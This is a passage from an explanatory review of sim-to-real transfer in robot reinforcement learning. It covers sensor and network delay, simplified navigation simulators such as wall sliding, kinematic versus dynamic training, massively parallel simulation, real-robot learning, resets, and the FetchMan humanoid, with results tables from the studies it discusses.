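van der Heijden, Kober and colleagues (2025), in *REX*, measured what happens when the simulator leaves out delay. They flew a Crazyflie, a popular research drone that weighs 27 grams, and recorded its commands and movements. They then replayed the commands in a simulator and searched for the physical properties and hidden delays that best reproduced the recorded flight. The largest hidden delay was 34 milliseconds, between the program that sent the commands and the drone's response.

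They trained one policy with these delays and one without, both to fly in circles as fast as possible. The table shows the average distance from the intended path.

| Radius of the circle | With delay, simulated | With delay, real | Without delay, simulated | Without delay, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 cm | 6 cm | 2 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.75 m | 3 cm | 4 cm | 2 cm | 19 cm |
| 0.5 m | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 24 cm |

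Choosing between the two policies by their simulated scores would have favored the one trained without delay, which flew worse on the real drone. In simulation, it was at least as accurate as the policy trained with delay and about 15 percent faster, because it could fly more aggressively. On the real drone, it wobbled around the path and was also slower on the smallest circle.

In a second experiment, van der Heijden and colleagues used a motor to swing a pendulum upright, with only camera images as input. They found that a policy trained without delay could work on the real machine, provided a separate program predicted the pendulum's state at the moment the next command would take effect. Firoiu and colleagues used the same remedy in Super Smash Bros., but with a learned model instead of a physical one.

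Besides being delayed, real sensor readings can be noisy or drift. Tan and colleagues withheld the Minitaur's compass direction from its policy because the real measurement drifts quickly, and withheld its motor speeds because they are noisy. They also compared policies that received four readings of the body's tilt and rotation with policies that received the eight motor angles as well. The extra readings raised scores in simulation but lowered them on the real robot. They believe that with more readings, a real observation is less likely to resemble anything from training. Designers can easily give a policy many exact measurements in simulation, but each one gives the policy another way to depend on the simulator.

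### Unreliable networks

If the policy runs on a different computer from the robot, messages between them can arrive late, at irregular intervals or not at all. In *CALF*, Purves and Liò (2026) tested whether training with these problems helps. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and finding a key and a door in a grid. The tasks ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, which was connected by a real network to a desktop running the policy. The table shows the average score for balancing the pole, out of 500.

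| Training | No network | Ethernet cable | Normal Wi-Fi | Poor Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without delay | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| With a fixed delay of 50 ms | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| With varying delays and lost messages | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Poor Wi-Fi here means an average latency of 80 milliseconds, with large variations and a tenth of the messages lost. The grid task showed the same pattern with smaller differences. On poor Wi-Fi, success rose from 44 percent after training without delay to 74 percent after training with varying delays and lost messages.

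The benefit is clear, but its cause is less certain. The policy trained without delay scored 288 over the Ethernet cable, which added only about 2 milliseconds of delay and lost no messages. The same policy scored 310 with a simulated delay of 30 milliseconds, so something other than the network, perhaps the slower computer, must account for part of the loss.

Purves and Liò also conclude that irregular delays and lost messages do more harm than a constant delay. In a separate comparison on poor Wi-Fi, policies trained with only one of these problems scored 315 for irregular delays, 308 for lost messages and 275 for a constant delay of 50 milliseconds. But training with the same constant delay scored 218 in the main experiment. That 57-point difference between the two tests is larger than the differences used to support the conclusion. Neither of Purves and Liò's tasks involved a real motor,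 but Mahmood and colleagues' trouble with Wi-Fi on a real robot arm suggests that irregular timing matters.

### Giving the policy its own delay

A policy trained across many delays must use behaviour that is acceptable for all of them, unless its observation indicates which one applies. Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, therefore add two numbers to the observation: the time the policy takes to compute an action and the interval between sensor readings. A robot can measure both while it runs, and both vary in practice. On the model car used in the experiments, a camera set to 30 images a second delivered images 20 to 45 milliseconds apart. Computing an action took 15 to 20 milliseconds on the car's graphics processor and up to 34 milliseconds on its main processor.

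The researchers trained two kinds of policy in simulation with computing times from 10 to 120 milliseconds, and gave only one kind the two extra numbers. Both kinds then drove the real car, a 1/18-scale model, around a 7.3-metre track. At 20 milliseconds, each kind completed 20 of 24 laps. At 60 milliseconds, the policies with the extra numbers completed 17 laps and the others 11. At 100 milliseconds, they completed 13 and 7.

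In simulation, the informed policies also slowed as the delay grew, from 1.50 to 1.40 metres per second, mainly in the bends. The other policies drove at about 1.45 metres per second whatever the delay, because a single camera image contains no information about its age. With 24 laps per setting, neither difference on the real track is conclusive alone, but both favour the informed policies, which also did better on two simulated walking robots.

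Even so, the informed policies failed to complete almost half their laps with a delay of 100 milliseconds. A policy that receives the delay as an input can drive more cautiously, but its images are still old. The method also covers only delays that the robot can measure directly. A motor's lag does not appear in any timestamp, so Sandha and colleagues' car could not report it to the policy. Someone would first have to estimate the lag from recorded movements, as van der Heijden and colleagues did for their drone.

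## Simplified space: grids, graphs, teleporting and sliding along walls

A navigation policy usually decides only where to go next and leaves the motors to a separate controller. Its training environment can therefore leave out most contact physics. The environment often simplifies space as well, and each simplification removes something a real robot has to do. The world may consist of grid cells or a few fixed viewpoints, the agent may always know its exact position, and it may slide along a wall instead of stopping when it hits one.

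### Grid cells and exact positions

In a grid world, each move takes the agent to the centre of a neighbouring cell. After ten moves forward it is exactly ten cells further on, so it doesn't need to learn to correct its course. A real robot whose heading is 3 degrees off ends up about half a metre to one side after ten metres. A grid agent also fits into every free cell and needs no room to turn, so it has no reason to learn to judge whether a gap is wide enough or whether its rear will hit something as it turns.

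Many simulators with continuous space still give the agent its exact position. In point-goal navigation, a common task, the agent receives the distance and direction to its destination at every step, so it doesn't have to learn to locate itself from what it sees. Real robots have no such sensor indoors. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that the position error of LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, averaged about 40 centimetres when it relied on its wheels and motion sensors, and 7 centimetres with a laser scanner. The task required the robot to stop within 20 centimetres of its destination, so the average error without the scanner was about twice the permitted distance.

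### From viewpoint graphs to continuous motion

In instruction-following navigation, an agent has to follow written directions, such as "go down the hall, turn left at the desk and stop by the kettle," in a building it has never seen. Researchers have removed the simplifications from this task step by step, which makes it a good case for measuring what each one hides.

The standard data set, Room-to-Room, uses panoramic photographs of real buildings, taken from an average of 117 viewpoints in each. The viewpoints form a graph, with links between those that have a passable route between them. The agent picks a neighbouring viewpoint, about two metres away, and the simulator replaces the current panorama with the one taken there.

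In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) point out that the agent does not have to find out where it can walk, because the graph contains only passable routes, even in an unfamiliar building. The agent also does not have to steer around furniture between viewpoints, and it cannot get stuck. The simulator supplies its position, so it does not have to keep track of where it is.

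Krantz and colleagues rebuilt the task in Habitat, a simulator that lets agents move freely through 3D scans of the same buildings. The agent had one forward-facing camera and moved 25 centimetres or turned 15 degrees at a time. Routes that had taken four to six jumps now took 56 actions on average. They could not convert 23 percent of the routes, for example because the scan had a hole or someone had moved a chair between photographs.

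Their best agent reached its goal in 32 percent of attempts in unfamiliar buildings. To compare it with graph-trained agents, they translated its paths into jumps between viewpoints and entered them in the original benchmark. It succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best graph-trained agent in the comparison. This overstates the difference, because about a fifth of the benchmark's routes were impossible for their agent and some of its paths translated badly. They estimate that these problems lowered its score by about 10 points on a measure that also takes path length into account, which still leaves the graph-trained agents well ahead.

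A much simpler agent picks a random direction and keeps going, without using its camera or the instructions. It reached the goal in 16.3 percent of attempts on the graph and about 3 percent in continuous space, where it ran into things. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but a graph with no dead ends clearly makes it easier to reach the goal by chance.

Low success rates in continuous space also reflect more than language understanding. A basic trained agent succeeded in 20 percent of attempts with instructions and 17 percent without them, so most of its successes seem to have come from learning what typical routes look like.

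### A graph-trained agent on a real robot

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested a graph-trained agent on a TurtleBot2, a low-cost wheeled robot, fitted with a 360-degree camera. The robot had to follow 111 written instructions in a 325-square-metre office that was not in the training data. It succeeded on an instruction if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal. The researchers also scanned the office into the simulator to test the same routes there. The table shows how the success rate changed as they replaced parts of the simulation.

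| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulation, photographs from a professional scanner | 55.9% |
| Simulation, photographs from the robot's camera | 49.5% |
| The same, after training with random colour changes | 52.0% |
| Real robot, with a map and the viewpoint graph | 46.8% |
| Real robot, without either | 22.5% |

With the map and graph, standard navigation software drove the robot from one viewpoint to the next without collisions. The success rate was only 5.2 percentage points lower than in simulation with the same camera. Anderson and colleagues attribute this loss to images taken slightly out of position, and note that people sometimes walked through the office. Jumping between viewpoints is therefore a reasonable substitute for driving in an already mapped building.

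The robot's performance dropped far more when it had to find the viewpoints itself. A separate neural network used the camera and a laser scanner to propose up to five places to go next, but only 29 percent of its proposals were within half a metre of a real viewpoint. The network missed narrow gaps between bookshelves, and the robot once tried to go down a spiral staircase. The researchers removed the map and the graph together, so the experiment does not separate their effects, but they attribute most of the 24-point drop to the proposed places.

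*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) describes an instruction-following robot that steers like a car and uses no map made in advance. Such a robot cannot turn on the spot, which is one of the few standard actions in the continuous simulation, so even this more realistic simulation assumes a particular kind of body.

### Falls, smooth motion and camera height

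Habitat moves its agent exactly as commanded unless something is in the way. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-following models on simulated robots that could fall over or get stuck. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid, the success rates of three models trained in Habitat fell by 10, 16 and 18 percentage points in unfamiliar buildings, to 15.0, 16.0 and 22.4 percent. Wang and colleagues summarise the loss as 34 percent of the original success rate, but the figures for these three models work out to between 40 and 50 percent. The humanoid fell over in 9 to 15 percent of attempts.

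Walking explains only part of this drop. The model that lost 16 points was the type that had reached 32 percent in Krantz and colleagues' experiment. In the new simulator, it succeeded in 16.0 percent of attempts when the humanoid walked and 21.7 percent when it glided smoothly. About 10 of the 16 points were therefore lost even without walking. Different images are one likely reason. Wang and colleagues also left out routes with stairs, so the two sets of routes were not identical.

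Camera height mattered even more on the Aliengo, a four-legged robot whose camera is about half a metre above the floor. The same model succeeded in 4.7 percent of attempts on this robot. Training on data from the Aliengo raised this to 17.0 percent, and adding data from the humanoid, the Aliengo and a wheeled robot to the original data raised it to 23.8 percent. The model had evidently learned what rooms look like from one height, and it needed training data from other heights to learn those too.

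### Sliding along walls

When an agent hits a wall in Habitat, the default setting lets it slide along the wall, as characters in video games do. If an agent touching a wall tries to move 25 centimetres forward into it at an angle of 30 degrees, it slides about 22 centimetres along the wall, whereas a real robot with a bumper stops. The simulated agent therefore does not need to learn to keep its distance from walls or to free itself after touching one.

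Kadian and colleagues found that agents used sliding to take shortcuts. A common score for navigation is *SPL*, success weighted by path length:

SPL = average of S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p is the distance the agent travelled. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end. If the agent slid around a corner during a step, that line cut through the wall, and the agent got credit for a shorter path than it had taken.

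To find out whether simulated scores predict real ones, Kadian and colleagues scanned a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles. They then ran nine policies both in the scan and on a real LoCoBot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. For each simulator setting, they calculated the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient:

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)² )

where s_i and r_i are the scores of policy i in simulation and reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all nine policies. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The coefficient compares scores, not rankings, so the researchers also counted the pairs of policies whose order was reversed on the real robot.

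They tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the agent's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. The original setting also had no random error, so the improvement in the table comes entirely from switching off sliding.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.60 | 0.88 |
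| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, so there were few differences between policies to compare with the real results. The tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the setting using the same nine policies and the same room they used to calculate the correlation. Even with the tuned setting, 5 of the 36 pairs of policies were in the wrong order.

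The experiment changed how the simulator tested the policies, not how they were trained, so it is weaker evidence that training with sliding harms a real robot's performance. Among policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for two trained without it. Those two had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. *Out of the Box* (2021), which describes moving Habitat agents into a real office, also reports that the agents often exploited sliding in simulation.

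Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, separated the effects on training from those on testing. Their two agents had to reach a place shown in a photograph. One was a small network that learned everything by reinforcement learning. The other had a larger vision network, already trained to estimate the relative position of two photographs. The table gives their success rates, all in simulation.

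| Training | Test | Small agent | Agent with pretrained vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then without | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Training with sliding clearly harmed the agent with pretrained vision. When tested without sliding, it succeeded in 59.5 percent of attempts, compared with 81.7 percent for the version trained without sliding. Most failures of the agent trained with sliding were time-outs, as expected of an agent that gets stuck on obstacles.

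The small agent did better after training with sliding, even when tested without it. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent without sliding gets stuck so often that it rarely sees the goal and learns little about recognising it. In support of this, they transferred only the vision part of the agent trained with sliding and continued training without sliding, which raised success from 31.7 to 38.5 percent. An unrealistic shortcut can therefore help early in training, as long as the agent later practises without it. Sliding was still Habitat's default in 2025, though most of the published navigation code that Monaci and colleagues examined switched it off.

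### Simple motion against detailed physics

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) argues that less realistic physics in a navigation simulator can give better transfer. Its policies received a depth image and the position of the goal. Once per second, they chose the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

They trained these policies in two ways. In *kinematic* training, the simulator placed the robot directly where the chosen speeds would take it in one second, or left it in place if it would collide there. In *dynamic* training, a walking controller turned the same speeds into torques at the leg joints, and the simulator calculated the motion and contacts 240 times per second.

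The experiments used three four-legged robots (Unitree's A1 and Aliengo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot) and two simulators (Habitat and iGibson). Each policy trained for three days on eight graphics cards. The kinematic policies generally did better, even in tests that simulated the legs, which their training had not included. In these tests, A1 policies trained in iGibson succeeded 62.1 percent of the time after kinematic training and 24.2 percent after dynamic training.

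The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby. For each type of training, three separately trained policies ran the same five routes, making 15 runs. The table gives the averages. A close approach means Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot | Real SPL | Commands per run | Close approaches per run |
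|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 0.28 | 108 | 41 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | about 67% | 0.47 | 77 | 13 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 0.83 | 26 | 3 |
| Kinematic with measured errors, Habitat | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 23 | 3 |

A caption in the paper gives the dynamic policies' success rate as 20 to 60 percent, but that range matches their simulation scores. On the real robot, the policies often commanded low speeds and got stuck near obstacles.

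The difference between 15 successes and 6 is too large to plausibly be chance. But the test covered only five routes in one lobby, and it was lenient. Success depended only on where the robot finished, and Spot's own collision avoidance stayed on and kept it about 10 centimetres from obstacles, so a policy that would otherwise have scraped the furniture could still succeed.

It is less clear that the simpler physics was itself an advantage. Kinematic simulation is much faster, so the A1's kinematic policies learned from about 500 million steps, while its dynamic policies learned from about 50 million, even with seven days of training instead of three. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't show which kind of simulation leads to more learning per step.

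Wang and colleagues came closer to answering this by training two versions of the same instruction-following model from scratch, one on recorded routes where the humanoid walked and the other on recorded routes where it moved smoothly. Learning from recordings removes most of the advantage of a fast simulator. When both versions then had to walk in unfamiliar buildings, the one trained with walking succeeded in 18.8 percent of attempts and the other in 13.5 percent. Simulating the walk therefore helped when the amounts of data were similar. But training and testing used the same walking controller, an advantage that Truong and colleagues' dynamic policies did not have on Spot.

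Truong and colleagues also argue that dynamic policies overfit by learning quirks of one simulator that don't apply elsewhere. The A1's dynamic policies trained in Habitat did worse in iGibson, and the difference grew from 7.8 to 27.2 percentage points as training went from 12 to 50 million steps. That fits the explanation, but the difference could also grow because a policy that starts with near-zero success in both simulators improves faster in the one where it trains. The real-world results fit less well, because the iGibson policies succeeded far more often on the real Spot than in simulation. That would be odd if they failed mainly because they depended on simulated physics. Perhaps Spot's own controller walks better than the simulated one.

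Boston Dynamics does not publish that controller, so the researchers simulated a different one. The experiment therefore compares simple motion with detailed motion from the wrong controller, and a detailed model of the right one might have done better. The real controller also kept Spot balanced and followed the commanded speeds, so the policy never had to deal with contact forces. Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to such tasks and say that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers still requires accurate physics.

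### Fitting simple motion to the real robot

Truong and colleagues trained their best policies with simple but imperfect motion. They measured 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded and the speeds Spot reached, then added random errors of that size to the simulation. The real-world success rate was already 100 percent, but SPL rose from 0.83 to 0.89.

Idealised motion can cause trouble even when a robot reaches its goal. *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019) criticises earlier navigation policies that ignored dynamics, because they made real robots move jerkily, stopping and starting. Kadian and colleagues found that frequent stops and turns also made LoCoBot's position estimate worse, so they increased each turn from 10 to 30 degrees to make the robot stop less often.

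Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, tested idealised motion under stricter conditions. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2 in a fast two-dimensional simulator, then sent the real robot through a curved passage and between clusters of obstacles. The robot could move at up to 1 metre per second, twice the limit for Truong and colleagues' Spot, and an attempt succeeded only if it reached the goal without touching anything. The policy trained with the simulator's standard motion model succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, and the policy trained with their method succeeded in all 20.

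The method keeps the simulator simple but fits it to recordings of the real robot, with about 45 minutes of training data for the Go2. A small neural network predicts how far the robot will move and turn, given its measured speed and recent commands. A separate formula predicts the next speed the robot's sensors will report. The policy receives that speed and the previous five, which show how the robot has been responding. Training the policy then took about five minutes on one graphics card, so the more realistic simulator kept most of the speed that made kinematic training attractive.

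Qian and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a wheeled robot, the Jackal, on 100 obstacle courses in a physics simulator. With a route planner, the full method succeeded in 92.0 percent of attempts. Replacing the fitted motion model with the standard one lowered this to 76.0 percent, and removing the past speeds lowered it to 81.3 percent. But the fitted motion model alone reached only 82.0 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for a policy with none of the changes. Accurate motion seems to help mainly when the policy can also observe how the robot responds. These figures appear to come from one trained policy per version, so differences of a few points could be chance.

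The most surprising result was that success dropped to 46.7 percent when the researchers kept the same fitted motion network but calculated the speed reading from the predicted motion instead of modelling the sensor separately. This was much worse than using the simulator's standard motion and standard readings. The fitted network also uses the speed reading to predict the next movement, so unrealistic readings may have distorted the simulated motion as well as what the policy observed.

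Simplification can fail for more acrobatic movements. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) trained policies for a Unitree Go1 in a simulation that reduced the robot to a single rigid body. On the real Go1, one of these policies trotted without falling, though its speed was consistently off. A backflip that worked in the simplified simulation ended with the robot on its back. Stretching out the legs makes a real body harder to rotate, and the simplified model left this out. After further training with a full simulated body, the robot landed the flip.

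## Years of practice in hours: speed, resets and harmless failure

Simulated robots get far more practice than real ones, mainly because one computer can run thousands of them at once. Suppose a graphics card computes 100,000 control steps per second across all the simulated robots, and the policy acts at 50 Hz. Together, the robots gain 2,000 seconds of experience every second, or about 83 days every hour. A real robot gains at most an hour of experience per hour, and less if it stops for charging or repairs.

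### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

Training programs used to run the physics on a computer's main processor and the neural network on its graphics card. After every step, the program had to copy the robots' states to the graphics card and the actions back. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that keeps the physics, the rewards and the learning on the graphics card, so almost nothing needs copying. Graphics cards are good at doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, which suits simulating thousands of copies of the same robot.

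OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube in 30 hours, using 384 computers and eight graphics cards. Makoviychuk and colleagues later reached similar performance in about an hour on a single, newer card. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in four minutes, but it was a generic test figure and not a model of a real robot.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same simulator to train the four-legged ANYmal. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, updated the policy after every 24 control steps and stopped after 1,500 updates. This produced 147 million control steps, or 34 days of experience at 50 Hz, in under 20 minutes. Each robot practised for only 12 minutes of simulated time, which is slower than real time, so the speed came entirely from the number of robots.

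Adding simulated robots helps only up to a point, because the algorithm collects a fixed number of steps before each update and so gets fewer consecutive steps from each robot. Learning suffered below about 25 steps per robot, or half a second, because the algorithm needs several rewards in a row to evaluate an action. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots. A real ANYmal then went up and down stairs using the trained policy, but its map of the ground was less accurate than in simulation, and the researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

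According to *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure later simulated thousands of its Figure 02 humanoids and collected years of data in a few hours. This is plausible, since a year of experience would take about three and a half hours at the speed of the ANYmal experiment. A single policy trained on this data then controlled ten real robots without adjustment, but Figure published no success rates.

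In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, one of the shortest training times for a real humanoid. Their algorithms reuse stored experience, whereas PPO discards experience after each update. In simulation, the robots walked on rough ground and received a push every few seconds.

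Short training times matter because the first policy rarely works on the real robot. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers run the policy on the hardware, discover something the simulator left out, correct the simulator and train again. If training takes 15 minutes instead of a day, developers can repeat this cycle many times in an afternoon.

### Learning on a real robot

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) showed in *A Walk in the Park* that a real robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, can also learn to walk in 20 minutes. It chose an action 20 times a second, and a laptop updated the value estimates 20 times between actions. The robot learned to walk forward on foam tiles, a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark, training from scratch on each.

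The A1's training took about as long as the simulated ANYmal training, but used 20,000 control steps instead of 147 million. ANYmal's extra practice produced a more versatile policy, which followed speed commands and climbed 20-centimetre steps in simulation. The A1 learned only to walk forward on the ground it trained on, but nobody had to model how its feet sink into bark.

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) reduced the real-world practice robots needed by training a world model on their experience. The policy then practised inside this model on thousands of imagined sequences at once. An A1 quadruped that started on its back learned in one hour to roll over, stand up and walk. After eight hours of learning, a robot arm moved balls between two bins at a rate close to that of people controlling it with a joystick.

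Tasks that need precision usually require more human help. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot undo. The training program learns from both these corrections and the robot's own attempts.

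In *VLA-Precision*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to the vision-language-action model π₀.₅. Their robots performed nine chemistry tasks, such as moving glass sample holders between racks and putting a stopper in a bottle.

| Study | Task | Practice on the real robot | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Walking forward | 20 minutes | Walked on all five surfaces | Lifting and turning the robot at the edge of the area |
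| Wu and colleagues | Getting up and walking | 1 hour | Walked, in a single training run | Moving the robot at the edge of the area |
| Luo and colleagues | Assembly, handing over objects, flipping objects in a pan | 1 to 2.5 hours per task, 6 for a timing belt | 100% success | 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, corrections on most tasks, some resets by hand |
| Su and colleagues | Nine chemistry tasks | 46 minutes per task on average | 98.3% success | 60 to 120 demonstrations per task, corrections |

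The practice times leave out much of the human work. In *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, about as long as the average practice in the chemistry experiment. Human corrections also seem to account for part of the success. In *IG-RFT* (2026), robots succeeded in 18.8 percent of attempts after imitating demonstrations and 40 percent after one round of reinforcement learning. The success rate reached 85 percent after another round with human corrections, but that round also gave the robots more practice.

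High success rates do not always carry over to new tasks. When Su and colleagues tried HIL-SERL on their chemistry tasks, it succeeded in 2.8 percent of attempts. Objects in many of these tasks could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 40 centimetres, and some had to fit within a quarter of a millimetre. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but HIL-SERL also performed poorly in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). On that paper's hardest assembly task, HIL-SERL reached a success rate of 10 percent in 140 minutes, while the paper's new method reached 62.5 percent in 122 minutes.

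Some methods need much more practice. RL-100, another recent method, averages 12.1 hours per task, according to Su and colleagues. More robots can share the work, but matching the ANYmal simulation would take about 2,500 of them.

### Resets, wear and damage

A simulator resets a robot by overwriting its position with new numbers. On hardware, a person or the robot has to put the objects back. Luo and colleagues made this easier in one task by having the robot push a memory card fully into its slot without closing the locks that would hold it there, so that the card could come out again for the next attempt.

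Real practice also wears out the robot. Wu and colleagues list wear over many hours of training as a limitation of their method, because the robot may need repairs. Training accidents can hurt people, and NVIDIA's *R²D²* points out that high-speed collisions are almost impossible to practise safely in the real world. Simulation avoids both wear and injury, but the reward doesn't penalize behaviour that would cause them on a real robot unless the designer adds a penalty.

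Suppose a robot earns r points per control step and has a probability q of falling at each step. If a fall ends the episode and costs nothing else, the value of its gait is

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99, a careful gait that earns 1 point per step and never falls is worth 100 points. A reckless gait that earns 1.2 points per step but has a 0.1 percent chance of falling on each one is worth about 109. Training would therefore favour the reckless gait, even though at 50 Hz it falls every 20 seconds on average. The designer would have to subtract more than 101 points per fall to make the careful gait worth more.

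Designers may notice a mistake in the reward only when they watch the robot. Smith and colleagues first rewarded the A1 for its speed in whatever direction its body was facing. The robot learned to dive forward, because falling quickly onto its head counted as fast forward movement. They corrected this by measuring speed along the ground. Thousands of simulated robots could make the same mistake without any damage, but with a real robot, designers discover it only after the robot hits its head.

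### Learning to recover

If a training episode ends when the robot falls, the policy never learns what to do next. Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground, so their policies are trained to stay upright after a push but not to stand up from the floor. A real robot running such a policy needs a separate recovery program or a person to lift it.

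The A1 in *DayDreamer* did learn to recover, because its falls did not end the training. After it learned to walk, the researchers repeatedly knocked it over with a pole. Within ten minutes it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back up after hard ones. This was a single run, and the researchers did not train another robot with resets for comparison.

Robots can also learn to recover from falls in simulation, if designers start some episodes with the robot on the ground and let it continue after a fall. Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to get up this way. Simulation is a good place to practise recovery because simulated falls are harmless, but robots don't learn it when designers end every episode at a fall.

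*Reset-free learning* is meant to let robots practise without someone preparing each attempt. Luo and colleagues cite several papers on it, including one by Sharma and colleagues (2021). A common method trains a second policy to undo what the first did, so after one policy puts a peg in a hole, the other practises taking it out. The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* used a learned policy to stand up after a fall, but people still had to turn it around at the edge of the training area.

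A second policy that resets the scene cannot repair a broken glass. An agent that practises with unlimited replacements gets no signal that breaking an object is worse than dropping it if both end the attempt with no reward. To teach the difference, the designer has to penalise irreversible mistakes more heavily or carry the damage over into later episodes. HIL-SERL's human supervisor prevents some of these mistakes during training but is absent once the robot works alone.

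### FetchMan: practice in 150,000 scenes

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid entirely in simulation to fetch objects, which requires it to walk, recognise things and grasp them. First, a scripted program that knew the exact position of everything produced 150,000 demonstrations of walking to a bowl and picking it up, in about as many indoor scenes. The demonstrations amount to about 650 hours of robot experience and took about 40 hours to generate on one graphics card.

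This is only 16 times as fast as real time, compared with about 2,500 times for the ANYmal training. The difference probably comes from the more complicated scenes, the two camera images the policy receives at each step and the planning needed for each grasp. The two projects also used different graphics cards.

A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations succeeded in 40 percent of simulated attempts with 5,000 demonstrations and 67 percent with 50,000, but tripling that number brought no improvement. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to the scripted program, which switched from walking to reaching at a moment the policy could not identify from its camera images. The policy often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away.

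Reinforcement learning then improved the policy with the help of a reset that only a simulator can provide. The program put the robot in exactly the same situation eight times, so that differences between the attempts came only from the policy's own random choices. Each attempt received a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program compared it with the other attempts in its group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

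where μ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the policy moves towards the actions in the successful attempts. Groups with eight successes or eight failures teach nothing, and the program discards them. On a real robot, someone would have to restore the robot, the bowl and everything around them to exactly the same position each time.

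| Training | Full task, simulated | Full task, real | Grasping only, simulated | Grasping only, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67% | 56.7% | 75% | 72.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% | 79% | 77.2% |

The policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on the real robot in new scenes, compared with 17 of 30 after imitation alone. This difference could be due to chance, but simulated tests with 100 attempts per policy also showed an improvement. Most of the gain was in the full task, as one would expect if the policy had learned when to stop walking and start reaching. The simulated scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each policy using the same 100 starting situations used for scoring.

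Two changes to the imitation policy each made it transfer far worse to the real robot. Replacing the image encoder reduced its success rate from 67 to 42 percent in simulation, and the policy failed all ten real attempts at the full task. Having the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position reduced its success rate to 45 percent in simulation and zero on the real robot.

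Reinforcement learning also needed a good starting point. When it began with the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, success never rose above 42 percent. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that this was because too many groups of eight attempts failed completely. That explanation works only if some starting situations were much harder than others. If all were equally hard, a policy that succeeds 40 percent of the time would fail all eight attempts in fewer than 2 percent of groups. A policy for many kinds of object also started at 40 percent but improved to 62 percent. However, it had learned from 350,000 demonstrations and trained with twice as many groups.

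### Why walking benefits more than grasping

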